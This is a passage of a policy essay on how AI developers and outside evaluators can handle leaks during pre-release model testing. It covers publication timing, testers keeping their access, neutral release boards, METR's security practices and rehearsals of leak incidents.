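Another objection is that publishing after a leak encourages more leaks. This is a good argument against releasing the model early, because anyone impatient to use it would have a reason to leak. It is a weaker argument against publishing test results. Hobbyists who want to use a new model gain nothing from test scores, and a trader who has seen a confidential draft loses the advantage once its contents are public. Someone who leaks in protest does gain attention, but mostly from the leak itself.

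An employee who leaks because they believe the company is hiding a danger gets what they wanted when the evidence comes out. If the danger is real, the public benefits too, and the company could have removed the motive by publishing the evidence sooner.

Fixed publication dates further reduce the reward for leaking. Suppose a developer always publishes a summary of its test results 14 days before release. If someone leaks the results 20 days before release, the public learns them six days early. If the developer normally waits until release day, the same leak is 20 days early and worth much more to the leaker.

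Publishing everything could also discourage developers from looking for dangers. An AI-generated summary on PulseAugur attributes this concern to METR's 2025 proposals on what companies should share, which suggested giving some information only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Restricting access this way is sensible for findings that would help an attacker, but the case is weaker for findings that would only embarrass the company.

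### Keeping access after someone else's leak

When a developer suspends all testers after a leak, an evaluator that did nothing wrong can lose access too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before a review begins, which makes it harder for the developer to restrict them later. The agreement could state that a tester keeps access unless the logs point to that tester, and that any general suspension lasts only as long as it takes to issue new logins. During a suspension, evaluators could work at the developer's offices, as METR and Redwood Research did when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

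Evaluators also need records that can show they were not the source of a leak. At METR, only researchers working on an evaluation can generate or see the model's answers, and staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". These rules keep the number of possible sources small. METR also discloses its own security problems. In August it reported that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its public systems. It believed they had reached no sensitive information. Reporting such incidents makes an evaluator more credible when it denies responsibility for a leak.

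Good records will not help if the developer wants to remove a critical evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, describes its members as using outside assessments "where appropriate", and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August that Britain had not announced mandatory testing before release. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it relies on companies for access and free use of their models. METR acknowledged in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relationships had influenced some judgements, including how hard it resisted redactions. A leak would give a developer a convenient excuse to end such a relationship. The contract should require a developer that ends an evaluation early to disclose this publicly and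 give its reason.

### A neutral release board

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed in 2021 that someone other than the developer should choose who gets early access. A developer that picks its own testers can be accused of favouritism or of managing public opinion, and testers may fear losing access if they share unflattering results. A neutral "staged release board" would choose a wide range of testers and protect them from that pressure. The paper suggested federal auditors as an alternative.

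Liang and Bommasani, also at Stanford, developed a related idea with colleagues the following year. Under their plan, a researcher would apply to use a model, and a board of at least three reviewers, including the developer, would assess the proposal and make a recommendation. The developer would make the final decision. Liang and colleagues expected this to work because a developer that ignored the board would have to do so openly.

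*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) considers a board for a single company, which could also oversee individual releases. Such a board could get confidential information more easily than a neutral one, and fewer outsiders would need to know the company's secrets. But the company would appoint and fund it, so testers in a dispute with the company would have less reason to trust it. According to the paper, the board's usefulness would depend partly on whether its decisions were binding.

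A neutral board would be particularly useful after a leak, although none of these proposals was about leaks. It could hold a confidential copy of the developer's schedule and unfinished tests, and later check whether a new release date reflected new work. It could also decide whether the evidence against a suspended tester was good enough. A panel of three that reviews research proposals would be far too slow to respond to a stolen login, so the developer would have to close accounts first and let the board review the decision within a few days.

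A board could also leak secrets, and members who understood frontier models well might have ties to the companies. Government selection does not avoid favouritism either. US officials approved the first partners for GPT-5.6 in June, and the rules for such decisions are still secret. The most practical board seems to be one with a few vetted members, no power over emergency measures and a duty to publish any recommendation the developer rejects.

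### Preparing before outside testing begins

Before the first outside tester gets access, a developer should have a holding statement ready, a few sentences that staff can publish while they are still finding out what happened. It should confirm that the company is investigating and say when the next update will come, without denying anything that might turn out to be true. Someone with authority to approve it should be reachable at night.

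The developer should also have a draft of the system card by then, with each result marked as finished, preliminary or not started. After an information leak, it could publish the finished parts within hours. The draft could leak too, as Anthropic's announcement did, so the developer should not keep it in the tool that runs its website. The draft should also be accurate at every stage, because a leaked draft with gaps would do less damage than one filled in with expected scores.

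Each tester needs a separate login, even within the same organisation. If ten people share one, closing it stops the work of all ten, and the lab cannot tell from the logs which of them leaked it. METR requires staff to sign in with FIDO2, a standard that resists fake login pages, and restricts most services to devices it has approved, so a stolen password alone is not much use. METR also periodically reviews who still has access, which would catch the account of a contractor who has left.

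Careless talk is harder to control. METR warns its staff about poorly soundproofed rooms, meeting titles that appear on room-booking screens, and bets on prediction markets about subjects they may know from work. In one-to-one training, new employees answer mock questions to practise declining before a reporter asks. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses, and thanks people who handle confidential information carefully.

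A developer can rehearse each kind of leak. In one exercise, a reporter emails an accurate quotation from the draft system card. In another, requests from a tester's login start coming from an unfamiliar country. In a third, a file the size of the model's weights appears on a file-sharing network. Staff should time how long they take to revoke the login, reach the right software maintainers and agree on a statement, then check whether the statement was true. Anthropic's nine-minute reply to the late-night email about the Mythos draft is a good target. Some rehearsals should take place at weekends, when the people who can revoke a login may be harder to reach.
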